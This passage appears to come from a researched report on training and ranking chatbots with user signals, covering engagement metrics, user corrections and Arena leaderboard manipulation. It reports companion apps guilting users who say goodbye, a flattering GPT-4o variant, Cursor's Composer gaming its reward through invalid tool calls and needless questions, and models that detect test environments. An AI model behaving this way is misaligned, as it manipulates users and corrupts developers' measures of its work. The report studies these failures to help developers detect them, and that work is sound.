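Meta now uses the predictions only as additional scores when it selects training examples. The system generates several replies to a real message, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example for the next version. This is safer than training directly on the score because it limits how far the chatbot can move towards replies that the predictor scores too highly.

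These precautions help Meta predict engagement accurately, but they can't show whether engagement is the right goal. The annotators were also choosing the more engaging reply. Meta also tracks faults such as needless refusals and preachy language, but its published metrics don't measure whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

### Keeping users after they say goodbye

Engagement also rises if a chatbot makes it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this in apps that offer AI friends and romantic partners. Users often say goodbye before they leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, about 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore detect when a user is about to leave.

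The researchers tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of these replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used such appeals.

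The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended this, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. A chatbot might have learned such replies in training, picked them up from fiction or followed instructions to play a clingy character. Flourish shows only that a companion app can operate without such replies.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals taken from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

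| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
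| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people in the conversation longer. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no role for enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to an appeal. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and an engagement metric counts that reply as another message.

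A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people focused on the curiosity hook. The hook worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Participants who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the others did.

Using a curiosity hook when a user says goodbye is a simple form of gaming, and even a small amount of it could affect a product decision. Suppose an app has 100 conversations of 20 messages each, and 12 of them end with a goodbye. If the hook adds 3.4 messages to each of those 12, the total number of messages rises by about 2%. In an A/B test with enough users, the hook would appear to be an improvement.

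User backlash may not correct this either. People who read the possessive replies were much more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that tracks cancellations might remove those replies. But the curiosity hook produced the most extra use without detectably increasing people's intention to leave. That result comes from one imagined exchange, and people might tire of the hook if they saw it every time they said goodbye.

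### Return rates at OpenAI

OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT by how long people stay. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign of success. In January 2026, as it prepared to test advertising, OpenAI repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. It does track whether people return each day, week or month, reasoning that people come back to a useful product.

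Return rate avoids an obvious fault of time spent as a metric. A chatbot that solves a problem in one message scores badly on time spent, but it gives the user a good reason to come back. People also come back for other reasons. A programmer will return in the morning if the chatbot's fix fails overnight, and so will someone who has started to rely on the chatbot for reassurance.

New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how an engagement metric influenced a decision at OpenAI. The company began to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which some staff found odd because it had previously cared about impressive research. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. That month, OpenAI tested several candidates for an update to GPT-4o. Four employees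 told the reporters that users preferred one of them, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH was the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going. If the team was right, the behaviour it objected to may also explain HH's higher return rate in the A/B test. Users who enjoyed the praise could have come back more often, and the test would have counted their extra visits in HH's favour.

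Pressure to raise use continued at OpenAI after the company had recognised the danger. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and was more willing to challenge delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

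A company can try to increase its daily users honestly, for instance by making the chatbot better at its job. It can also do this while keeping its promise not to maximise time spent, because someone who visits for one minute counts as a daily user. But if a safer version leads dependent users to visit less often, the number of daily users falls, and the developer needs other evidence to recognise that this drop is an improvement.

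### Is continued use a sign of value?

There are good reasons to use engagement metrics. Users can easily switch to a rival chatbot or do something else, so their continued use suggests that they value the product. Someone who keeps using it for months has had many chances to be disappointed, whereas a thumbs-up may reflect only a first impression of one answer. Usage data also include the majority of users who never give feedback, and they show when people leave because they are too annoyed to complain. A developer that dismisses how people choose to spend their time also risks substituting its own preferences for theirs.

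This argument works best when users can judge the results and have no special reason to stay. If programmers who are free to choose their tools keep using the same coding assistant, it is probably helping them. The argument is weaker for companionship products, because people may become attached and keep coming back whether or not the product does them any good.

Social media companies have relied on engagement for much longer, and researchers have checked it against what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter by comparing its engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry and hostile political content, and they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in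 News Curation* (2026) examined the news feeds of young adults. Feeds based on what participants said they wanted differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did.

Stated preferences have faults too. People may claim to want serious news because it sounds respectable, and Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference might show users more of what they already agree with. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop on industry practice, recommends better measures of quality and wider use of surveys about individual posts, but doesn't propose abandoning engagement.

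The best evidence on chatbots comes from a four-week experiment with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned participants to different degrees of warmth and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

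After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. A seven-day test such as Meta's would have measured the advantage while it was still near its peak. Participants never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

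Users of the warm versions showed more attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as the conversations lost their appeal. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely, at least within a month.

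Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their feelings had changed. For 45.2%, liking and attachment rose together, as defenders of engagement metrics would expect. Another 23.0% became more attached while liking the chatbot less. A developer who saw only that this group kept coming back would probably count them as satisfied.

Random variation in people's answers would put some of them in this group even if nothing had changed, so the 23.0% figure is less reliable than the comparison between randomly assigned versions. In that comparison, warm versions added about one person to the group for every 23 who used them. Discussing personal matters with a warm version added one for every 11, compared with discussing politics with a cold version.

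The experiment measured how people felt about the chatbot, not how much they would choose to use it. Data on ordinary use point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

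The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4o's most loyal users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Their loyalty could mean that GPT-4o gave them something valuable, or that they had come to depend on it. Asking them during the protest wouldn't show which, since they would say they wanted to keep it in either case. Their answers after a few months without it would be more informative.

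## Edits, retries and other corrections as evidence

Suppose a chatbot drafts an email that puts a meeting on Tuesday, and the user changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" before sending it. The edit shows the developer which word was wrong and what the user wanted instead, whereas a thumbs-down would have shown only that the user disliked the draft. The user also had to make the edit anyway to send the right date.

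*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can use an edit like this. The finished email can serve as a model answer in training. The draft and the finished email also form a pair in which the user preferred the second, much like a vote between two answers. Finally, the amount of editing roughly measures how far the draft fell short. A busy user may correct the day and leave a clumsy opening alone, so the finished email isn't necessarily a good model answer. Training on the pair is safer here because it assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft.

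Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how detailed the feedback was in their tests with planted errors, which were mostly in answers about coding and maths. The table shows how many errors each model fixed.

| What the feedback contained | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

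Feedback that said only that something was wrong, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, helped by 3 to 10 percentage points, while a full correction helped by 9 to 32 points. An AI model that knew the planted error wrote all this feedback, whereas real users' corrections would often be vaguer or mistaken.

### Reasons for correcting a good answer

Corrections take several forms, and each can have an innocent explanation.

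| What the user does | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the answer | Part of it is wrong | The user has a house style or new information |
| Undoes a change | The whole change is bad | The user was experimenting or has dropped the idea |
| Retries the same request | The answer is poor | The user wants several options |
| Rephrases the request | The system misunderstood | The first request was unclear |
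| Objects in words | The answer has a specific fault | The user has changed the requirements |

Corrections often have innocent explanations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That message reads like a correction, but nothing was wrong with the first recipe. When the researchers used a model to sort real users' critical feedback, it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A human checker agreed with most of the model's classifications.

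People also interrupt AI systems for mixed reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users interrupted to supply corrections or missing technical context in about 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. In 7% of cases they already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Claude assigned these reasons from the transcripts.

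Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, ran an experiment in which edits reflected a user's taste. GPT-4 simulated the user, editing summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a casual tone for emails to friends. After each substantial edit, the writing assistant guessed the preferences behind it, then applied its guesses from similar documents to the next one. Over 200 documents, this reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

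When the assistant guessed one set of preferences for every document, its summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than if it had learned nothing. A developer could make the same mistake on a larger scale by training a model for everyone on one company's house style. Edits that reflect taste are better used to personalise the product for the people who made them.

The size of an edit doesn't measure how serious the problem was. Gao and colleagues counted how many small pieces of text the user had to insert, delete or replace. By that measure, turning a sound summary into bullet points is a large correction. Adding a few missing words to a database command is a small one, even if without them the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones.

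### When users don't correct a bad answer

Both Gao et al. and Misra et al. treat an unedited answer as having caused the user no trouble. This assumption is reasonable for matters of taste, since people can usually tell whether they like a text, but much less safe for errors, because users can't correct an error they haven't noticed.

Polished work may discourage users from checking it. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts than in other conversations. Some users may have tested the work outside the chat, where Anthropic couldn't see them do it.

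Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessing teaching videos saw AI ratings, some with planted errors. They detected 29% of the 2-point errors and 55% of the 4-point errors. They were clearly less likely to say they agreed with wrong AI ratings than with right ones, but they changed their own ratings about equally often after seeing wrong ratings (21%) and right ones (17%). Changing one's own rating isn't the same as correcting the AI's, but the result suggests that asking people whether they agree can reveal doubts that their actions don't.

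People who know a subject well should notice more errors and so correct more, even when the answers are the same. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers to experts and the same 1,000 to novices, and 200 of them contain a mistake. Experts correct 60% of the mistakes and novices 15%. Each group also makes 50 edits for reasons of taste. The experts then make 170 corrections and the novices 80, so the assistant looks about twice as bad when experts use it.

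A growing product can therefore appear to improve just by attracting beginners. If the share of answers going to novices rises from 50% to 80%, the share of all answers that users correct falls from 12.5% to 9.8%, even though the assistant is no better. Such shifts can happen quickly. The number of Claude Code users, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

Data from Claude Code fit this account but don't prove it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users were also more likely to let Claude work without their approval at each step, so they may have used interruptions to stop mistakes that beginners blocked by refusing permission. They may also have set harder tasks.

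Novices sometimes abandon a session instead of correcting the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at sessions that had run into trouble, for example because a test failed. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The same data can't independently show that experts correct more, because Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

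### Training a coding model on corrections

Cursor uses corrections on a large scale to evaluate its coding agent. Heule and Katz describe two of the company's measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The first, Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. The second uses a language model to read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error report.

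In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on such signals. The company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs its own tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, kept edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest. If the first figure is a relative change, a Keep Rate of 60% would have risen to about 61.4%. Cursor gives no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could have put some users in a better mood. Because Cursor had trained Composer to improve these same signals, the test can't show whether the code got better.

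### How Composer gamed the corrections

Cursor at first discarded Composer's invalid tool calls from training. Discarding them can badly distort a score. Suppose Composer succeeds on 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones, scoring 1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

| What Composer does with hard tasks | Successes | Recorded failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts them | 62 | 38 | 24 |
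| Makes invalid calls, which Cursor discards | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| Makes invalid calls, which count as failures | 54 | 46 | 8 |

When invalid calls are discarded, Composer doubles its score by giving up on hard tasks. Its recorded success rate rises from 62% to 90%, while users get eight fewer successes. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, which makes attempting the hard tasks the better choice again.

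Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. In the example, attempting a hard task scores −0.6 on average and asking a question scores 0, so asking is better even if the answer doesn't help. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward counteracted the shift away from editing. The company noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and it changed the reward to stop the decline. It hasn't published the new formula.

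A fixed penalty for questions would be a crude fix. It would have to exceed 0.6 in this example to make Composer attempt hard tasks, and it would punish useful questions as much as evasive ones. Scoring a question by the outcome of the whole task would be better. A question that raises the chance of success from 20% to 80% would then score 0.6 on average, and one that changes nothing would score −0.6, the same as not asking. A small added penalty for taking the user's time would discourage pointless questions. This scoring may become easier if, as Jackson and colleagues expect, users give agents longer tasks and judge the complete result.

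The underlying fault was that Composer's behaviour could determine whether a case counted or could lose points. A developer can safely discard cases lost to a power cut, which a coding model can't normally cause, but discarding cases that time out or that users cancel is risky because a model can make both more common. To test any such rule, a developer can ask whether a different response to the same request could have changed how the rule applied.

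Sometimes a developer wants the model to have this control. For example, Cursor wants Tab to withhold a suggestion when programmers would probably reject it. Even then, the developer should track how often the model withholds suggestions.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report.

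One clear advantage of live training is that the model can't behave well only when it detects a test. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the research lead for Composer 2 said that models can sometimes tell when their environment is fake, and then try tricks to get a better reward there.

Cursor's examples give less support to the idea that users will expose cheating. Cursor found the excess questions through monitoring rather than user complaints. Each user saw only a polite request for clarification, and the problem was visible only in the totals. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the invalid calls. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations if they look for it. According to Pulse 2.0's article *Cursor*, the company found new kinds of reward hacking in Composer 2.5's synthetic training tasks.

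Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the reward captures what users want. Users are likely to expose cheating that slows them down or breaks their code, but unlikely to expose a hidden security flaw or a test that checks nothing. They are also harmed by the cheating until the developer fixes it.

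*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes two other defences. The company looks for consistent movement across several live measures instead of optimising one, and it compares those measures with results on a private set of tasks drawn from its engineers' own work. The live measures can reveal code that passes an automatic grader but frustrates programmers. Poor results on the private tasks can reveal that a model has learned to please users without solving their problems.

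### Why AI judges undervalue corrections

In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, the AI judge that did badly on real conversations also undervalued feedback on answers with planted errors. The large model fixed more errors when it revised these answers with feedback, but the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, with ties in the rest.

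Some of those preferences may have been justified, because both revisions had often fixed the error and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge chose that revision 55% of the time when the large model had written both revisions, and 81% of the time when the small model had. Ties were counted as mistakes by the judge.

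The judge could recognise the planted errors when they were almost the only difference between two answers, and preferred the original to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many ways, and the judge seems to have given too much weight to style. Models revising without feedback made relatively more changes to style and fewer to content.

Judges also did worse on problems that were hard for them to solve. The large model, acting as judge, picked the small model's corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% of the time when it needed feedback. Corrections are most valuable when the model can't find the error alone, which is also when a similar model is least reliable as a judge.

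This may explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a reward model scored answers written without user feedback higher than answers written with it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers, so they haven't shown that training on corrections improves a model.

### When learning from reactions decays

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested training over much longer periods, in 127 runs of up to a year each. Small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes.

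Most of the runs used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a suitable product. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Letting it also read the user's reaction didn't prevent the decline. In five runs of that kind, each lasting a year, the average score ended at 5.

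Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret the users' reactions, but it couldn't reliably distinguish politeness from approval. After one failed attempt to buy shoes, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the model gave the attempt the maximum score. Three of the five models trained on its scores collapsed after the first night. Each of those three had been trained on one to three such failures.

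An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, compared with 16% for its predecessor. After two weeks, four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by the model trained on true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they had learned from were real successes. Clear praise was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

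Even a system that interpreted users' reactions perfectly couldn't learn from them what the users don't know. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the company's database and often thanked the agent after it had failed to do what they asked. About 80% of the conversations accepted as successes were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions. The rate also fell to 13% when the model learned from true outcomes, so mistaken thanks may not explain the whole decline. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

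This kind of learning is probably less fragile than the shopping results suggest. The models learned to do little except complete a purchase, and a few bad examples were enough to make them stop buying. Larger models with real users might hold up better. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do instead of what they say, since someone who politely gives up still doesn't buy anything. A later return or cancellation could also reveal a failure that the customer hadn't noticed.

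### Checking a correction stream

A developer should first count every attempt, including those that end in an error, a question, a cancellation or silence. If the share of any of these changes after an update, the developer should find out why before trusting the correction rate. Cursor already does some of this, with alerts that Heule and Katz describe as going off when tool errors rise well above their usual level for a given tool and model. These alerts could detect a model that has begun to make invalid calls on purpose, provided the developer doesn't accept the higher rate as normal for the new version.

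Reviewing a random sample of uncorrected answers shows how many errors users miss. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and users correct 800 of them. Reviewers find that 500 of those corrections fixed real errors and the rest were matters of taste. They also check a random 200 of the 9,200 uncorrected answers and find errors in 20, which suggests about 920 errors in all 9,200. Users therefore caught about 35% of the errors (500 out of 1,420). If corrections fall after an update, the developer can repeat the review to see whether the assistant is making fewer errors or users are missing more of them. The reviewers need to know the subject and have time to test the answers, or they will miss the same errors as the users.

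Developers should also compare correction rates among users of similar skill. In the earlier example, the overall rate fell from 12.5% to 9.8% as novices joined, but it stayed at 17% among experts and 8% among novices. Separate figures would have shown that the assistant hadn't improved. Developers should measure skill before the comparison starts, for instance with a short test, because inferring it from how often users correct the assistant would be circular. They can also give the same answers to experts and novices. Errors that only the experts correct are the most likely to go unnoticed in ordinary use.

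## Public leaderboards built on user votes

Developers can keep thumbs ratings, usage figures and corrections private. A public leaderboard turns users' votes into a ranking that customers, journalists and investors can see, so a developer gains from a higher score even if its staff know the product is no better.

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was renamed LMArena before taking its current name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. The site picks two models, without naming them, to answer a visitor's prompt. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes by pressing one of the buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

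Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a voter will prefer the higher-scoring model. Voters should prefer that model 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points, and about 52% of the time when it leads by 16.

### Who votes, and what a high place is worth

By June 2026 Arena had 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes over 700 million conversations, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That is about 12 votes per 100 conversations, a much higher rate than thumbs buttons get, even though some of those conversations were in a mode without voting. The text leaderboard alone is based on more than 5 million votes (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

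ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다* quotes Arena's developers as expecting their users to be mainly AI enthusiasts and researchers, so the voters are not a representative sample of the public. The prompts reflect these users' interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a released sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions concerned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. That shift would help a multilingual model even if the model itself had not improved.

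A high ranking is good publicity. When Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced that it ranked first on every Arena leaderboard. Rankings can also influence which models customers choose and which companies investors fund.

Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), and at $3.1 billion in October. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June. Much of what Arena sells is evaluation for the companies it ranks, and Sacra says Arena's revenue grows with how much testing they do. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to welcome private testing, though that isn't evidence that a customer can buy a better score.

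### Testing many versions and publishing one

AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this practice using data from 2 million battles (comparisons between two models) and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They started the project after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than rivals' models.

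From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google on Arena's main leaderboard. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the owner of each unnamed model by asking the model. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

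Testing several versions of a model is normal engineering, but publishing only the best result inflates the score, because every measured score includes some luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300 and a standard error of 8 points. The highest score among them will on average be 1,316, two standard errors above the true score. A rival that submitted a single, equally good model would on average score 1,300.

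| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | With a standard error of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Quadrupling the votes for each variant would halve the standard error and therefore the excess.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two results were within the margin of error. That is correct, and because the gap is due to chance, a company that may publish only the higher score can gain 17 points and pass four other models without improving its own.

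The paper's simulations suggest far larger gains, but they are weak evidence. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Under the table's method, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

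### What fresh votes can correct

Arena first answered the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, not the highest score from testing. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the main point, which is that a company can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

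Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release, under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This is a sound remedy for luck, because a variant that was lucky in testing has no reason to be lucky again after release. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the excess from a lucky score at once, but pooling them with the old votes would remove it slowly. If Arena pools 2,000 test votes with 2,000 fresh ones, a 16-point excess falls only to 8 points, and it takes 14,000 fresh votes to bring it down to 2.

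Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that Arena's visitors really prefer. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores with these voters have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is again 8. The best measured score will then be about 26 points above the average variant's true score. About 10 of those points are luck and will fade as fresh votes come in, leaving a real advantage of about 16.

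LMArena argues that letting companies test several variants is a benefit, since a good benchmark should help them find their best models. This is persuasive if Arena's voters want what other users want, but otherwise the company has found the variant best suited to Arena. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every tested variant's score and limiting each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Under its policy, Arena still allows multiple variants, within the system's capacity, and shares test results privately.

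The model tested on a leaderboard can differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, and people who tried the public version wondered why. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays the likely explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Companies that want a score listed at launch, before general release, must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

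### Learning from the test

Companies also receive data from Arena, because a developer that hosts its own model sees the visitor prompts routed to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A company's share grows when it has private variants on Arena and when its models are selected for battles more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

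LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any company may submit variants. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this difference is due to definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to almost 39%.

Such data can be useful because prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

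| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on Arena's questions but not on general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. The researchers defended ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation comes from comparing different companies' models. It doesn't show that a model trained to do well on ArenaHard would gain as much from human voters. The experiment suggests that training on Arena data is likely to help a model on the leaderboard, but it doesn't establish by how much.

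### Style and style control

Voters often can't check an answer, but they can see at once whether it looks thorough. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, argues that this rewards presentation over accuracy. It describes the Arena version of Maverick answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI's staff also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

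Surge AI's figure for how often its staff disagreed with Arena voters needs caution, because the company sells a competing kind of evaluation and many prompts have no single best answer. If voters had only two options, random votes would have disagreed with its staff about half the time. But Arena's votes placed GPT-4 far above early open models, which random votes couldn't do reliably.

Arena tries to separate style from substance by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model, a method it calls style control. With answer length as the only feature, the extended model is

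log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score) + w × (A's length − B's length)

where w measures how much voters favour length. Suppose w is 0.2 per 100 words, and A and B are equally good but A writes 200 words more. The length term is then 0.4, so A wins 60% of the votes, and an ordinary ranking would put it about 70 points ahead. The extended model attributes those wins to length and gives both models the same score. It can estimate w because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt, even between the same two models.

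The adjustment may overcorrect if the extra 200 words are useful. It also corrects only for features that Arena counts. A word count doesn't detect flattery or false confidence, and Arena's voters have clearly preferred answers that agree with users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter.

In October 2026 Arena added a ranking for some faults that a voter might overlook. According to IT之家, the ranking measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or report unfinished tasks as complete.

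### Voting for a model whatever it says

Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested that protection in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Models have recognisable writing styles, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified a target model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tried.

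The researchers then simulated an attack offline, using Arena's historical votes. Their attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier labelled a response as the target's, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Target's move | Votes cast | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
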